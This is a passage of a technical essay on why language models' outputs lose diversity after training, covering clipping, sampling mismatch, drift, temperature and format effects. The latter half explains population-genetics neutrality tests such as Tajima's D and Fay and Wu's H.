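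The covariance rule predicts no change at all, because a coin toss has no correlation with how likely an answer was. But the rule ignores clipping and keeps only effects proportional to the size of the update. Chen and colleagues worked out the next-largest effect, which depends on the square of the update size. Consider a choice between two answers with probabilities *p* and 1 − *p*. Random rewards are as likely to raise the log-odds, log[*p*/(1 − *p*)], as to lower them. At *p* = 0.5, a push in either direction makes the choice less even, so entropy falls. At *p* = 0.9, a push of 0.5 takes *p* up to 0.94 or down to 0.85. Entropy starts at 0.325 nats and ends at either 0.236 or 0.431. Those two values average 0.333, so entropy rises slightly. In general, the average change has the opposite sign to

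1 + (1 − 2*p*) log[*p*/(1 − *p*)],

which is positive when *p* lies between 0.176 and 0.824. Most of a language model's choices of the next token are more lopsided than that, which fits the rise in entropy without clipping.

Clipping works as follows. GRPO often makes several small updates from one batch of answers, and clipping keeps them from moving the model too far. Let *r* be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the batch, and let *A* be its advantage. For each token, the algorithm tries to increase the smaller of

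*rA* and clip(*r*, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*)*A*,

where the clip function replaces any *r* outside the range with the nearest limit. A common choice of *ε* is 0.2. Once a rewarded token has become 20% more likely, a further increase earns nothing and the algorithm stops pushing it up. It also stops pushing a penalized token down once that token has become 20% less likely.

The upper limit mainly restrains rare tokens. A token that starts with a probability above 0.83 (1/1.2) can't become 20% more likely, because probabilities stop at 1, so the upper limit never affects it. A token with probability 0.01 reaches the limit at 0.012. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examines the effects of the two limits separately. The upper limit lowers entropy because it stops rare tokens from gaining more probability, and the lower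 limit raises entropy because it stops them from losing more. With both limits at 20%, the upper one had the larger effect, and coin-toss rewards reduced entropy in models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families.

The proof requires that one token usually has nearly all the probability. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the top token had a probability of at least 99% at 63% of positions before training and at 86% after 360 updates. Park and colleagues also started from random weights, which spread probability almost evenly over the vocabulary. In that case, coin-toss rewards left entropy roughly constant.

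Another experiment tested the two effects in a real network with real rewards. After one update, the model was copied, and each copy was given the same second update under a different clipping rule. Compared with no clipping, the lower limit alone raised entropy by 0.0005 nats, the upper limit alone lowered it by 0.0016, and both together lowered it by 0.0009. These changes come from a single update, and training involves hundreds.

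Real rewards reduced entropy beyond what clipping explains. With the upper clipping limit switched off and the lower one kept at 20%, entropy rose under coin-toss rewards and fell under real ones. The comparison is imperfect because the two runs used Qwen models of different sizes. A developer could train the same model twice, once on the grader's scores and once on coin tosses, to measure how much of the lost diversity is due to the grader.

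Rising accuracy is no substitute for that control. Chen and colleagues found that coin-toss rewards with clipping also improved a Llama model's score on a mathematics test. They argue that a strong model's answers are mostly right already, so random rewards do less damage and extra concentration can help. An examiner who saw accuracy rise while entropy fell therefore couldn't conclude that the grader distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The amount of clipping wouldn't reveal the cause either, since clipping affected no more than 0.2% of tokens in the Qwen runs.

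### A mismatch between sampling and learning

A mismatch in sampling can also reverse the direction in which entropy moves. To avoid nonsense, training software often draws answers only from the most likely tokens but computes the update as if it had drawn them from the full distribution. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (Wang, Steeves and Liu, 2026) proves that, under this mismatch, adding the same positive amount to every advantage lowers entropy by pulling the model towards the narrower distribution it sampled from, while adding a negative amount raises entropy by pushing the model away from it. Without the mismatch, neither has any effect on average, to first order.

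GRPO's advantages sum to zero within a group, but their average per token can be negative. The update often counts every token equally, which gives more weight to long answers, and those fail more often. About 30% of the answers from the 2-billion-parameter model that Wang and colleagues trained ran into the length limit. When they counted those answers as failures, the average advantage per token was −0.08 and entropy rose. When they left those answers out of the update, the average was +0.30 and entropy fell. The change in entropy per update differed by 0.021 nats between the two rules, but by less than 0.001 when the software sampled from the full distribution.

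The failure rule's discouragement of long answers does not alone explain the change in entropy, because the rule also discouraged them under full sampling, where entropy hardly differed. Two developers with the same grader and questions could therefore end up with models of very different diversity because their software treats unfinished answers differently. Of 55 training systems and recipes with disclosed sampling methods, seven had this mismatch and no correction for it.

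### Losing words by chance

Drift can also remove variety when a new model learns from an old one's output. Riis proves that if the model draws each word independently, the loss exactly follows the *Wright–Fisher process*, the standard model of genetic drift.

Riis used batches of 120,000 tokens in a demonstration with Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction. A word with frequency *p* is missing from a batch of *M* tokens with probability (1 − *p*)^*M*, so a word that occurs once in 100,000 tokens has a 30% chance of vanishing in one generation. A phrase that occurs once in a million has an 89% chance. Distinctive phrases therefore disappear well before the words in them do. A model that has lost a phrase has to predict the next word from a shorter stretch of text, and its prose becomes more generic.

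Keeping some of the old text slows the loss of diversity. If each generation replaces only a fraction *α* of the corpus, the variance from drift is multiplied by *α*². Replacing half the text cuts the variance to a quarter, and a word missing from the new batch survives in the half that remains.

Riis then compares unfiltered with filtered publication. If models publish whatever they generate, drift removes longer-range structure from the shared corpus until it settles into text that a model with a short memory could reproduce exactly. If a filter favours quality, correctness or novelty, structure beyond the models' memory can survive indefinitely, because text that lacks it is less likely to pass. The proof covers filters that weight texts gradually, not ones with a sharp cutoff. Filters can also make output more repetitive, as happened in the Conan Doyle demonstration, where the filter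 favoured text able to continue for another five tokens.

The size of a change is more informative than its direction. Suppose a new model learns from a million answers by an old model that says "oak" 55% of the time. Drift would typically move that share by less than a tenth of a percentage point. It could still erase rare words, but it couldn't turn a 55% answer into a 95% one in a single generation. Repeating the experiment also helps distinguish drift from selection. If 25 new models each learned from their own batch of 100 answers, drift would leave their average share of "oak" between about 53% and 57%. A filter twice as likely to keep "oak" as any other answer would raise the average to 71%.

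### Training on few sources

A model that learns from a few authors loses diversity much as a population with few founders does. The most detailed measurements come from Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*. They studied Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released copies from every stage of training. Three versions with 7 billion parameters start from the same base model:

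- *Think* learned to write out its reasoning from about 2.3 million examples by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. It then trained on preferences between pairs of answers and finally on rewards.
- *Instruct* started from Think after the first of those stages. It learned from about 2.2 million further examples, which came from a wider range of sources and omitted the reasoning, and then went through the same two later stages.
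- *RL-Zero* trained on rewards alone. It has six variants, with rewards for mathematics, code, following instructions or a mixture.

Karouzos and colleagues gave 13 models 15 tasks, from summaries and code to short stories and contested moral questions. They drew 16 answers to each prompt at the same temperature and removed the written reasoning before measuring anything. The table shows the change in diversity, measured by the average distance between answers' embeddings, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

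| Version | Learning from examples | Training on preferences | Training on rewards | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The largest loss in the table came from imitating two teachers, at a stage where no grader scored the model's outputs. The results for Instruct support the explanation that narrow data caused this loss. Instruct started from the already narrowed Think model, but learning from more varied sources restored a median of 40% of the lost diversity. However, the two sets of examples also differed in subject and format, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of teachers. Earlier selection may also have caused some of the narrowness. DeepSeek-R1 had gone through reinforcement learning, so its examples could pass on the effects of an earlier grader to a model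 which that grader never scored.

The 93% for RL-Zero is weak evidence that rewards hardly affect diversity, because these models had also changed little in other ways. They solved between 50% and 61% of a set of school mathematics problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. Training Instruct with rewards removed 37% of the base model's diversity on the same problems. The table also can't rank the three kinds of training by how much diversity each would remove from a fresh model, because the order of the stages matters. Training on preferences removed little diversity from Think, probably because Think had little left.

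Part of the loss was simply mistakes disappearing. Wrong answers can differ in many ways, so a model that makes fewer of them looks less diverse even if its right answers are as varied as before. On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues compared the loss among all answers with the loss among correct ones:

| Task | Share of the loss that remains among correct answers |
|---|---|
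| Following precise instructions | 83% |
| Mathematics (three sets) | 57–64% |
| Python problems (MBPP) | 38% |
| Python problems (HumanEval) | under 10% |

On HumanEval, nearly all the apparent loss of diversity occurred because there were fewer broken programs. Anyone looking for a hidden objective should therefore measure diversity among correct answers wherever a program can check them.

Outputs can also become narrower in meaning while their wording becomes more varied. On short-story prompts, a measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in Think, while the distance between the stories' embeddings fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The measure also penalizes phrases repeated within a single story, so some of the rise may reflect less repetition there. Still, an examiner who counted only word sequences would have reported a large gain in diversity. On questions about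 contested values, Think lost 78% of its embedding diversity, yet its answers to the same question still contradicted one another more often than they agreed. Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether the contradictions reflected a real range of views or incoherence.

Parikh measured one-word answers without using embeddings and also found that fine-tuning on examples reduced diversity the most. In the larger OLMo model, the entropy of the answers averaged 3.19 bits per category in the base version, 1.35 after fine-tuning on examples, and 1.09 after the two later stages. Part of the first drop came from learning to answer at all, since base models often continue a question instead of answering it. To get around this, Parikh looked at the probabilities that the base model gave to about six popular answers in each category. The base model already ranked the most popular answer first in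 68% of categories, compared with 17% expected by chance, and fine-tuning did not raise that figure. Fine-tuning seems to have made the model more often give answers it already ranked highly.

The word "serendipity" first appeared in this model's outputs after fine-tuning, but it could have come from the training data. Only 395 of the 2.15 million training examples contain the word, but some of those include a simulated tool that returns random words, and it returned "serendipity" most often. This evidence is only a correlation, but it could explain the word's appearance without a grader having favored it.

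### Temperature and reasoning

An operator can narrow a model's outputs without any training by lowering the sampling temperature. Sampling at temperature *T* replaces each token's probability *p* with a value proportional to *p*^(1/*T*). At *T* = 0.5, probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 become 0.53, 0.30, 0.13 and 0.03, and the effective number of answers falls from 3.6 to 2.9. Changing the temperature is equivalent to exponential tilting with log *p* as the score, so a low temperature has the same effect as rewarding the model for outputs it was already likely to produce.

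Temperature can't change how one-token answers rank by frequency, but a real grader can. If "maple" was less common than "oak" in the reference model and is more common now, temperature is not the explanation. For temperature to be the explanation, a single value of *T* must also account for the change on every prompt. Longer answers are less clear-cut, because the software applies the temperature at each token, which can reorder whole answers.

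Parikh used temperature to separate models that sample widely from models with unusual preferences. The measure was *surprisal*, which is high when a model gives answers that other models rarely give. At a requested temperature of 1, WizardLM-2 was among the most unusual of the 105 models, with 3.04 bits. At temperature 0 it scored 0.94 bits, the lowest of any model, so its most likely answers were conventional. In contrast, when asked for a cheese, Claude Fable 5 answered "gouda" instead of the usual "cheddar" in all eight runs, so its preference was stable.

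Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, tested whether a low temperature explains lost diversity by raising the temperature of ten open models. They simulated 150 people who each named a colour for each of 199 words, twice, and compared the variation within each simulated person with the variation between people. In a second task, the models judged which animals or politicians were most alike. Neither temperatures as high as 2.0 nor prompts describing a particular person produced the diversity of real people. In pairs of related models, the one trained further on preferences was generally less diverse.

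Written reasoning is another possible cause of lost diversity. When Karouzos and colleagues made Think skip its reasoning, diversity was not restored on most tasks, but it rose on two summarization tasks, despite their conclusion that skipping reasoning never restores it. The distance between answers rose from 0.16 to 0.32 on one, close to the base model's 0.35, and from 0.09 to 0.22 on the other. The quality of the summaries fell sharply, so the extra variety may come largely from bad ones. In Parikh's one-word test, reasoning made most models' answers more conventional. The effect of reasoning on diversity therefore seems to depend on the task, and an examiner should use the same reasoning setting for both samples.

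### Format and wording

Even the requested format affects which answer a model chooses. In *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, Parikh (2026) repeated 31 of the one-word questions, adding only a request to reply in JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data. The share of "serendipity" among answers to "Pick a word" rose from 41% to 64%, and the number of different words fell from 52 to 36. Across all the questions, the entropy of the pooled answers fell by 0.20 bits.

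XML, another data format, had the same effect. YAML and CSV made no reliable difference overall, and asking for the answer in square brackets made answers slightly more varied. Individual models repeated themselves only a little more than in ordinary chat, which suggests that services weren't lowering the temperature when they detected a request for JSON. Parikh suspects the cause is training models to use software tools, which often requires them to answer in JSON or XML. If so, the narrowing comes from earlier training but appears only in certain formats.

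The output format can also change a model's most common answer. When asked for a colour, Claude Fable 5 never gave the answer "cerulean" in ordinary chat but always gave it in JSON. Anyone comparing one model's JSON logs with another's chat transcripts could easily mistake an effect of format for a difference between the models.

Comparisons with a base model have a related problem, because chat models receive each message inside a *template*, a set of markers that show who is speaking, while researchers usually give base models plain text. *The Price of Format* (2025) treats the template itself as a cause of collapse. It compares the full template with a fake one, which keeps the layout but has meaningless markers, and with plain labels such as "User" and "Assistant". If diversity is low only with the real markers, the model has learned to respond to those markers in particular, but if it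 is low with all three, the dialogue layout may be enough to lower it.

Small changes in wording also affect diversity. In Parikh's data, "diamond" made up 30% of answers to a request for a gemstone but 88% when the request was for "a precious stone". A request for an unusual fruit drew 12 different answers from 44 models, up from four when the request was for any fruit. But the models had moved to another set of stock answers, with "durian" and "rambutan" making up 78% of the responses.

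Schaeffer and colleagues tested how prompt wording affects the diversity of metaphors, using 15 models and 12 topics. When a model was told that it was a poet known for startling imagery, one embedding measure of diversity rose from 13.8 to 44.8. The effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a change that could be due to chance. A loss of diversity found with one prompt may therefore shrink or vanish with another, and an apparent recovery may come mostly from more varied phrasing, not more varied ideas.

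### Answers that many models share

If 105 models from more than twenty labs all name the oak, a hidden objective in one of them is a poor explanation. *Artificial Hivemind* measured such agreement by pooling 50 answers from each of 25 models. The 50 most similar answers came from about eight models. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this number would be one if the models had nothing in common and about 22 if they were interchangeable. They add that nobody knows what it would be for 25 truly varied writers answering the same question.

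One-word answers allow a comparison with people. In the survey of American undergraduates, the most common first answer took an average share of 36% across 20 categories. Among the models it took 69%, and the models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of the 20 categories. The clearest exception was countries, where two thirds of the students named the United States but only two of 820 model answers did. When Parikh counted each model only once, so that repetition by one model couldn't inflate the result, the effective number of answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people. The students were listing as many examples as they could, but that difference in procedure seems unlikely to explain so large a gap.

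Shared training text is a plausible cause, since base models already rank the popular answers highly, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the models' answers are more concentrated than those of the people in the survey. Models also learn from one another's outputs, and developers may use similar graders. *Artificial Hivemind* found that models trained to score answers tend to score common ones higher. Agreement between models does not rule out selection, which could have acted on many of them in the same direction. But since agreement can also have other causes, an examiner who suspects a particular model should look for answers that it gives more often than comparable models do.

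### Comparisons that expose each cause

A developer can run every comparison in the table below. Someone with access only to outputs can vary the format and wording, check which answers are correct, and query other models, but can't repeat the training.

| Cause | Comparison | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping | Train again with coin-toss rewards and the same settings | Diversity falls by about as much |
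| Mismatch between sampling and learning | Train again while sampling from the full distribution | The change in diversity disappears |
| Drift | Train several new models on separate batches of the old model's output | Each new model loses different words, and average frequencies stay the same |
| Few data sources | Fine-tune the same reference model on examples from many sources | Diversity falls much less |
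| Fewer wrong answers | Measure diversity among correct answers only | Little of the loss remains |
| Temperature | Sample the reference model at several lower temperatures | One temperature reproduces the new frequencies on every prompt |
| Format, template or wording | Put the same questions to both models in several forms | The loss appears in some forms and not in others |
| Sources shared by many models | Put the same questions to unrelated models and their base versions | They favour the same answers |

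## Tests based on how common each variant is

Two samples can contain the same amount of variety but distribute it differently. One may have many variants that each appear once, while another has a few variants that each appear in half the sample. Population geneticists use this difference to test for selection, because drift alone should leave a predictable mix of rare and common variants. The tests need only one present-day sample, which makes them attractive to an examiner who has a model's outputs but no reference model.

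### The mix expected without selection

The prediction comes from the *standard neutral model*, which assumes that no variant affects survival or reproduction, that the population keeps a constant size and mates at random, and that every mutation occurs at a site that has never mutated before. In a sample of *n* sequences of the same stretch of DNA, the new letter at a variable site appears in at least one sequence and at most *n* − 1. The *site frequency spectrum* is the number of sites at which the new letter appears once, twice and so on.

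Under this model, the expected number of sites with *i* copies of the new letter is *θ*/*i*, where *θ* = 4*Nu*, *N* is the number of individuals and *u* is the mutation rate per sequence per generation. *Expectation of the Site Frequency Spectrum* (Rogers and Wooding, 2021) explains this result by following the sample's family tree.

Any two of the population's 2*N* copies of the sequence have a 1/(2*N*) chance of descending from the same copy in the previous generation. Their most recent shared ancestor lived 2*N* generations ago on average. Among *k* sequences there are *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs, so the most recent ancestor shared by any two of them lived only 4*N*/[*k*(*k* − 1)] generations ago on average. Since then, the *k* lines of descent have together gained an average of *θ*/(*k* − 1) mutations.

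The tree of three sequences starts with two lines, and each gains *θ*/2 mutations before one of them splits. Mutations from the line that splits appear in two sequences, and those from the other line appear in one. The three lines then gain another *θ*/2 mutations in total before the present, each in a single sequence. The sample therefore has *θ* sites with one copy of the new letter and *θ*/2 sites with two.

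Later splits preserve the pattern. Suppose there are *k* − 1 lines and *θ*/*i* sites with *i* copies of the new letter. When a random line splits, a site with *i* − 1 copies gains one with probability (*i* − 1)/(*k* − 1), so on average *θ*/(*k* − 1) sites enter the *i*-copy group. A site already in that group gains a copy and leaves with probability *i*/(*k* − 1), so on average *θ*/(*k* − 1) sites also leave. Splits add no sites to the one-copy group, but new mutations add as many as it loses on average.

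### Two estimates of the same quantity

Nobody observes *θ* directly, but a sample gives two ways to estimate it. *Watterson's estimator*, published in 1975, uses *S*, the number of variable sites. Adding up the expected spectrum gives

E[*S*] = *θ*(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(*n* − 1)) = *a*₁*θ*,

so *S*/*a*₁ is an estimate of *θ*.

The other estimate is *π*, the average number of sites at which two sequences differ. A site with *i* copies of the new letter separates *i*(*n* − *i*) of the *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Multiplying by the expected number of such sites, *θ*/*i*, and adding up gives

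E[*π*] = *θ* Σ (*n* − *i*) / [*n*(*n* − 1)/2] = *θ*,

because the numbers from 1 to *n* − 1 add up to *n*(*n* − 1)/2.

The two estimates agree on average if the model is right, but departures from the model affect them differently. *Tests of neutrality* (Roch, 2012) writes both as weighted sums of the spectrum. Watterson's estimator, *S*/*a*₁, gives every variable site the same weight. In *π*, a site counts most when half the sequences carry each letter and least when only one sequence differs. An excess of rare variants therefore makes *π* smaller than *S*/*a*₁.

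### Tajima's D

In 1989 Fumio Tajima turned this difference into a test by dividing it by its standard deviation:

*D* = (*π* − *S*/*a*₁)/√*V*.

Under the neutral model,

- Var(*π*) = *b*₁*θ* + *b*₂*θ*²
- Var(*S*) = *a*₁*θ* + *a*₂*θ*²
- Cov(*π*, *S*) = *θ* + (½ + 1/*n*)*θ*².

The variance of the difference is Var(*π*) − 2Cov(*π*, *S*)/*a*₁ + Var(*S*)/*a*₁², which simplifies to *c*₁*θ* + *c*₂*θ*². Tajima then replaced *θ* with *S*/*a*₁ and *θ*² with *S*(*S* − 1)/(*a*₁² + *a*₂), whose expected value is *θ*². This gives

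*V* = *e*₁*S* + *e*₂*S*(*S* − 1).

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Calculating Tajima's D* (2005) works out the constants for ten sequences:

| Constant | Formula | Value for *n* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| *a*₁ | 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(*n* − 1) | 2.829 |
| *a*₂ | 1 + 1/2² + … + 1/(*n* − 1)² | 1.540 |
| *b*₁ | (*n* + 1)/[3(*n* − 1)] | 0.407 |
| *b*₂ | 2(*n*² + *n* + 3)/[9*n*(*n* − 1)] | 0.279 |
| *c*₁ | *b*₁ − 1/*a*₁ | 0.0539 |
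| *c*₂ | *b*₂ − (*n* + 2)/(*a*₁*n*) + *a*₂/*a*₁² | 0.0472 |
| *e*₁ | *c*₁/*a*₁ | 0.0191 |
| *e*₂ | *c*₂/(*a*₁² + *a*₂) | 0.00495 |

The example has 16 variable sites, so Watterson's estimate is 16/2.829 = 5.66. The variance is 0.0191 × 16 + 0.00495 × 16 × 15 = 1.49, and its square root is 1.22. If just one sequence differs from the rest at each site, each site separates 9 of the 45 pairs and *π* is 16 × 9/45 = 3.2. If the sequences split evenly at every site, *π* is 16 × 25/45 = 8.89. In the example, one sequence differs from the rest at 14 of the sites, four differ at another, and the sequences split evenly at the last.

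| Pattern at the 16 sites | *π* | *π* − *S*/*a*₁ | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sequence differs at every site | 3.20 | −2.46 | −2.0 |
| MIT OpenCourseWare's example | 3.89 | −1.77 | −1.4 |
| Half the sequences differ at every site | 8.89 | +3.23 | +2.6 |

By a common rule of thumb, values of *D* outside −2 to 2 are suspicious, because roughly 95% of a standard normal distribution lies in that range. With ten sequences and 16 variable sites, even the greatest possible excess of rare variants barely reaches the lower limit. The rule is also approximate. *An asymptotically normal test for the selective neutrality hypothesis* (Pinheiro, Pinheiro and Kiihl, 2008) reports strong theoretical evidence that *D* does not become normally distributed even in large samples, and recommends resampling to find the cutoffs. Geneticists often simulate the neutral model many times and see how often it produces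 a value as extreme as the one they observed.

Sampling more people reduces the standard deviation of *π* only slightly. With *θ* = 5.66, it is 3.35 for ten sequences and would still be 3.0 for an unlimited number. The extra sequences come from the same family tree, whose shape depends partly on chance. Other parts of the genome have different trees, so studying more of them is usually more informative than sampling more people.

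### Fay and Wu's H

Tajima's *D* has the same value whether a new letter appears in nine of ten sequences or in only one, because nine pairs of sequences differ at that position in both cases. But a selective sweep can make new letters very common. The favoured mutation first appears on one copy of a chromosome, and that copy's other variants spread with it. Recombination, which exchanges segments between chromosomes, can separate some of these variants from the favoured mutation before the sweep finishes, so they end up in nearly all sequences but not all.

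*Fay and Wu's H* measures this excess of common new variants. It subtracts from *π* a third estimate of *θ*, in which a site with *i* copies of the new letter has weight *i*²/[*n*(*n* − 1)/2]. The contribution of each site to *H* is therefore

*i*(*n* − 2*i*)/[*n*(*n* − 1)/2],

which is negative when more than half the sequences carry the new letter. The table shows the effect of a single site in a sample of ten. The expected numbers are for a neutral sample with 16 variable sites.

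| Sequences with the new letter | Expected number of sites | Effect of one site on *π* − *S*/*a*₁ | Effect of one site on *H* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7 | −0.15 | +0.18 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 0.00 | +0.27 |
| 3 | 1.9 | +0.11 | +0.27 |
| 4 | 1.4 | +0.18 | +0.18 |
| 5 | 1.1 | +0.20 | 0.00 |
| 6 | 0.9 | +0.18 | −0.27 |
| 7 | 0.8 | +0.11 | −0.62 |
| 8 | 0.7 | 0.00 | −1.07 |
| 9 | 0.6 | −0.15 | −1.60 |

One site with nine copies of the new letter cancels the effect on *H* of nine sites with one copy each. *H* therefore depends heavily on which letter is considered new, which geneticists usually infer from a related species. In MIT OpenCourseWare's example, every site has the letters A and T, and at two sites nine of the ten sequences have T. If T is new at every site, *H* is −0.89. If A is new at those two sites, *H* is +2.67. Tajima's *D* is −1.4 in both cases.

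Uneven sampling can also produce a strongly negative *H* without selection. In *Revisiting the false positive rate in detecting recent positive selection*, Xiang-Yu, Yang and colleagues (2016) simulated two neutral populations that exchanged almost no migrants, then drew 80 sequences from one and 20 from the other. The test gave false positives in 97.6% of cases. A new letter that has become universal in only one population contributes −0.97 to *H* if it appears in 80 of the 100 sequences, but only +0.24 if it appears in 20. Both contributions would be zero with 50 sequences from each population, which supports the paper's advice to draw equal samples from each location.

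*D* and *H* belong to a larger family of tests. *A General Framework for Neutrality Tests Based on the Site Frequency Spectrum* describes how to build such tests by subtracting one weighted estimate of *θ* from another. Changing the weights makes a test sensitive to a different part of the spectrum, but the null model stays the same, so a change in population size can still distort the result.

### The Ewens–Watterson test

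The *Ewens–Watterson test* can be used when a geneticist knows which version of a whole gene each person carries but not how the versions differ. It uses the number of copies of each version to calculate the observed chance of a match, or *homozygosity*, and compares this with the value expected for a neutral sample with the same number of versions.

Under the neutral model, a sample has the same probabilities as one built up sequence by sequence in the following way. Each new sequence either copies an existing version, with weight equal to the number of copies already present, or introduces a new version, with weight *θ*. The weights for a version that ends up with *nᵢ* copies multiply to *θ* × 1 × 2 × … × (*nᵢ* − 1). Counting the orders in which the sequences could have arrived then gives, for *k* versions listed in random order,

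P(*n*₁, …, *n*ₖ | *k*) ∝ 1/(*n*₁ × *n*₂ × … × *n*ₖ).

The mutation rate *θ* affects how many versions a sample contains, but once that number is known, it has no effect on how common each version should be. An analyst can therefore run the test without estimating *θ*.

Suppose a sample of ten sequences contains four versions. Without selection, the expected homozygosity is 0.37. If one version appears seven times and the others once each, the observed value is 0.52, the highest possible with four versions. Neutral samples with four versions produce this result 12% of the time, so it is weak evidence of selection. In a sample of 100, the corresponding split of 97, 1, 1 and 1 has a probability of 0.9% without selection.

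High homozygosity fits a sweep that has made one version dominant, while low homozygosity fits selection that keeps several versions common, as with the immune genes of the MHC. Xiang-Yu and colleagues describe a test by Cornuet and Luikart that uses nearly the same comparison to detect population bottlenecks. It compares observed with expected heterozygosity, which is one minus homozygosity. A bottleneck quickly removes rare versions, but this hardly changes heterozygosity because rare versions contributed little to it. The surviving versions are then more evenly distributed than expected for their number.

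### How population history imitates selection

Each sign of *D* has explanations that involve selection and others that do not.

| Result | With selection | Without selection |
|---|---|---|
| Negative *D* | A recent sweep, or harmful mutations that selection keeps rare | Population growth, or recovery from a severe bottleneck |
| Positive *D* | Selection that keeps several versions common | A recent mild bottleneck, isolated groups, or a few parents producing most of the offspring |

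A sweep and population growth both give a negative *D* because both produce a star-shaped family tree with many rare variants. After a sweep, all the sequences near the favoured mutation descend from a recent ancestor, and many of their lines separated at about the same time. Most mutations since then have occurred on separate lines, so each appears in only one sequence. In a population that has grown quickly, few lines share a recent ancestor because there are many possible parents. Most lines meet further back, when the population was small, so mutations again occur mostly on separate lines.

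MIT OpenCourseWare gives a real example of this ambiguity from part of the mitochondrial DNA. A sample of 77 sequences from Asia has a *D* of −2.02, while 72 sequences from Africa have a *D* of −0.53. Either population growth in Asia or a sweep could explain the more negative value. Looking at other parts of the mitochondrial DNA would not help much to distinguish the two, because it barely recombines and so all its sites share one family tree.

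A bottleneck can raise or lower *D*, depending partly on how long ago it occurred. In the example with 16 variable sites, a bottleneck that removes every letter found in only one sequence leaves two variable sites and raises *D* from −1.4 to +1.7. If 14 new mutations then appear, each in only one sequence, *D* returns to −1.4. Losing rare variants therefore raises *D* at first, and *D* becomes negative only as new mutations accumulate. Pinheiro and colleagues nevertheless say that a negative *D* can result from a recent bottleneck that eliminates rare variants.

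The effect of a bottleneck on *D* also depends on its severity. *A survey of methods and tools to detect recent and strong positive selection* explains that some lines of descent can pass back through a mild bottleneck without meeting. Teshima, Coop and Przeworski (2006), in *How reliable are empirical genomic scans for selective sweeps?*, modelled a human population that shrank from 11,000 people to 1,100 for 800 generations. In a population of 1,100, two lines meet with probability 1/2,200 per generation, so about e^(−800/2,200), or 70%, of pairs would reach the older, larger population without meeting. Variants from that population survive at middle frequencies, and *D* tends to be positive. If the population had shrunk to 110 people, fewer than 3% of pairs would have passed through the bottleneck without meeting. Almost the whole sample would then descend from one ancestor in the bottleneck,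 as it does after a sweep.

*Amount of Information Needed for Model Choice in Approximate Bayesian Computation* found this effect in simulations, where *D* fell as bottlenecks became more severe. However, in small samples with little variation, the values of *D* after the most severe bottleneck overlapped considerably with those from a population of constant size. A *D* near zero is therefore poor evidence that a population has had a simple history.

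Two different population histories can also give the same positive *D*. *Strong Signature of Natural Selection within an FHIT Intron* simulated a neutral population divided into four groups and another that had recently shrunk to 35% of its original size before expanding. Both had an average *D* of 0.4, compared with −0.08 under the standard model.

A population of constant size with no selection can still give an abnormal result. *High variance in reproductive success generates a false signature of a genetic bottleneck* simulated populations of constant size in which a few individuals had most of the offspring, with no genetic advantage. The average *D* rose to 1.24, and 37% of samples had a significantly positive value. When the variance in the number of offspring rose from 2 to 400, the false positive rate of a test for excess heterozygosity rose from 1% to 47%.

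### Error rates in simulations

Teshima and colleagues estimated how often unusual variation would lead researchers to the wrong parts of the genome. They simulated sets of 1,000 regions, with 50 placed next to a favoured mutation, and flagged the ten most extreme regions by each of three statistics. *Haplotype homozygosity* is the chance that two sequences match across a whole region. In the human model, a mutation with a 1% advantage came under selection just after the bottleneck.

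| Statistic | Flagged regions that were neutral, constant size | Flagged regions that were neutral, after bottleneck | Selected regions missed, after bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tajima's *D* | 14% | 58% | 92% |
| *π* | 0% | 21% | 84% |
| Haplotype homozygosity | 0% | 8% | 82% |

The percentages of flagged regions that were neutral are *false discovery rates*, whereas a false positive rate is the percentage of neutral regions that were flagged. After the bottleneck, about six of the ten regions flagged by *D* were neutral, but these were only 0.6% of the 950 neutral regions. A test can therefore have a low false positive rate even when most of the regions it flags are neutral. *D* still did much better than chance, since 95% of randomly chosen regions would have been neutral. The miss rates are high partly because the cutoff let even a perfect test find only ten of the 50 selected regions.

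*π* performed better than *D* in these simulations, but every region had the same mutation rate. In real genomes, a region can have a low *π* because it rarely mutates. Both parts of Tajima's *D* fall when the mutation rate is low, so *D* is less sensitive to differences in mutation rate.

Sweeps are harder to detect when the favoured variant was already common. Teshima and colleagues modelled maize domestication with 5% of regions next to a favoured variant, and flagged 5% of all regions. When selection acted on new mutations, 20.3% of the regions flagged by *D* were neutral, compared with 82.2% when it acted on a variant that had already drifted to a frequency of 5%. Such a variant exists on several genetic backgrounds, all of which can spread with it, so less of the surrounding diversity disappears. The same may be true of reinforcement learning, which acts on answers that a model already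 gives.

Selection can also be too recent to detect. In the human model, a mutation with a 1% advantage that arose 400 generations ago had reached an average frequency of only 10.4%, and it had almost no effect on any of the statistics.

More elaborate tests still make errors after bottlenecks. *The impact of equilibrium assumptions on tests of selection* (Crisci, Poh and colleagues, 2013) compared two kinds. SweepFinder and a faster version of it, SweeD, use the site frequency spectrum, while OmegaPlus uses *linkage*, the tendency of variants at neighbouring sites to occur together. When a neutral population had shrunk by 99% and recently recovered, OmegaPlus gave false positives in up to 91% of simulations. When a population of constant size had undergone a single strong sweep, it detected the sweep in only 46% of simulations. A positive result from OmegaPlus would therefore be poor evidence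 of selection in a population that might have had such a bottleneck.

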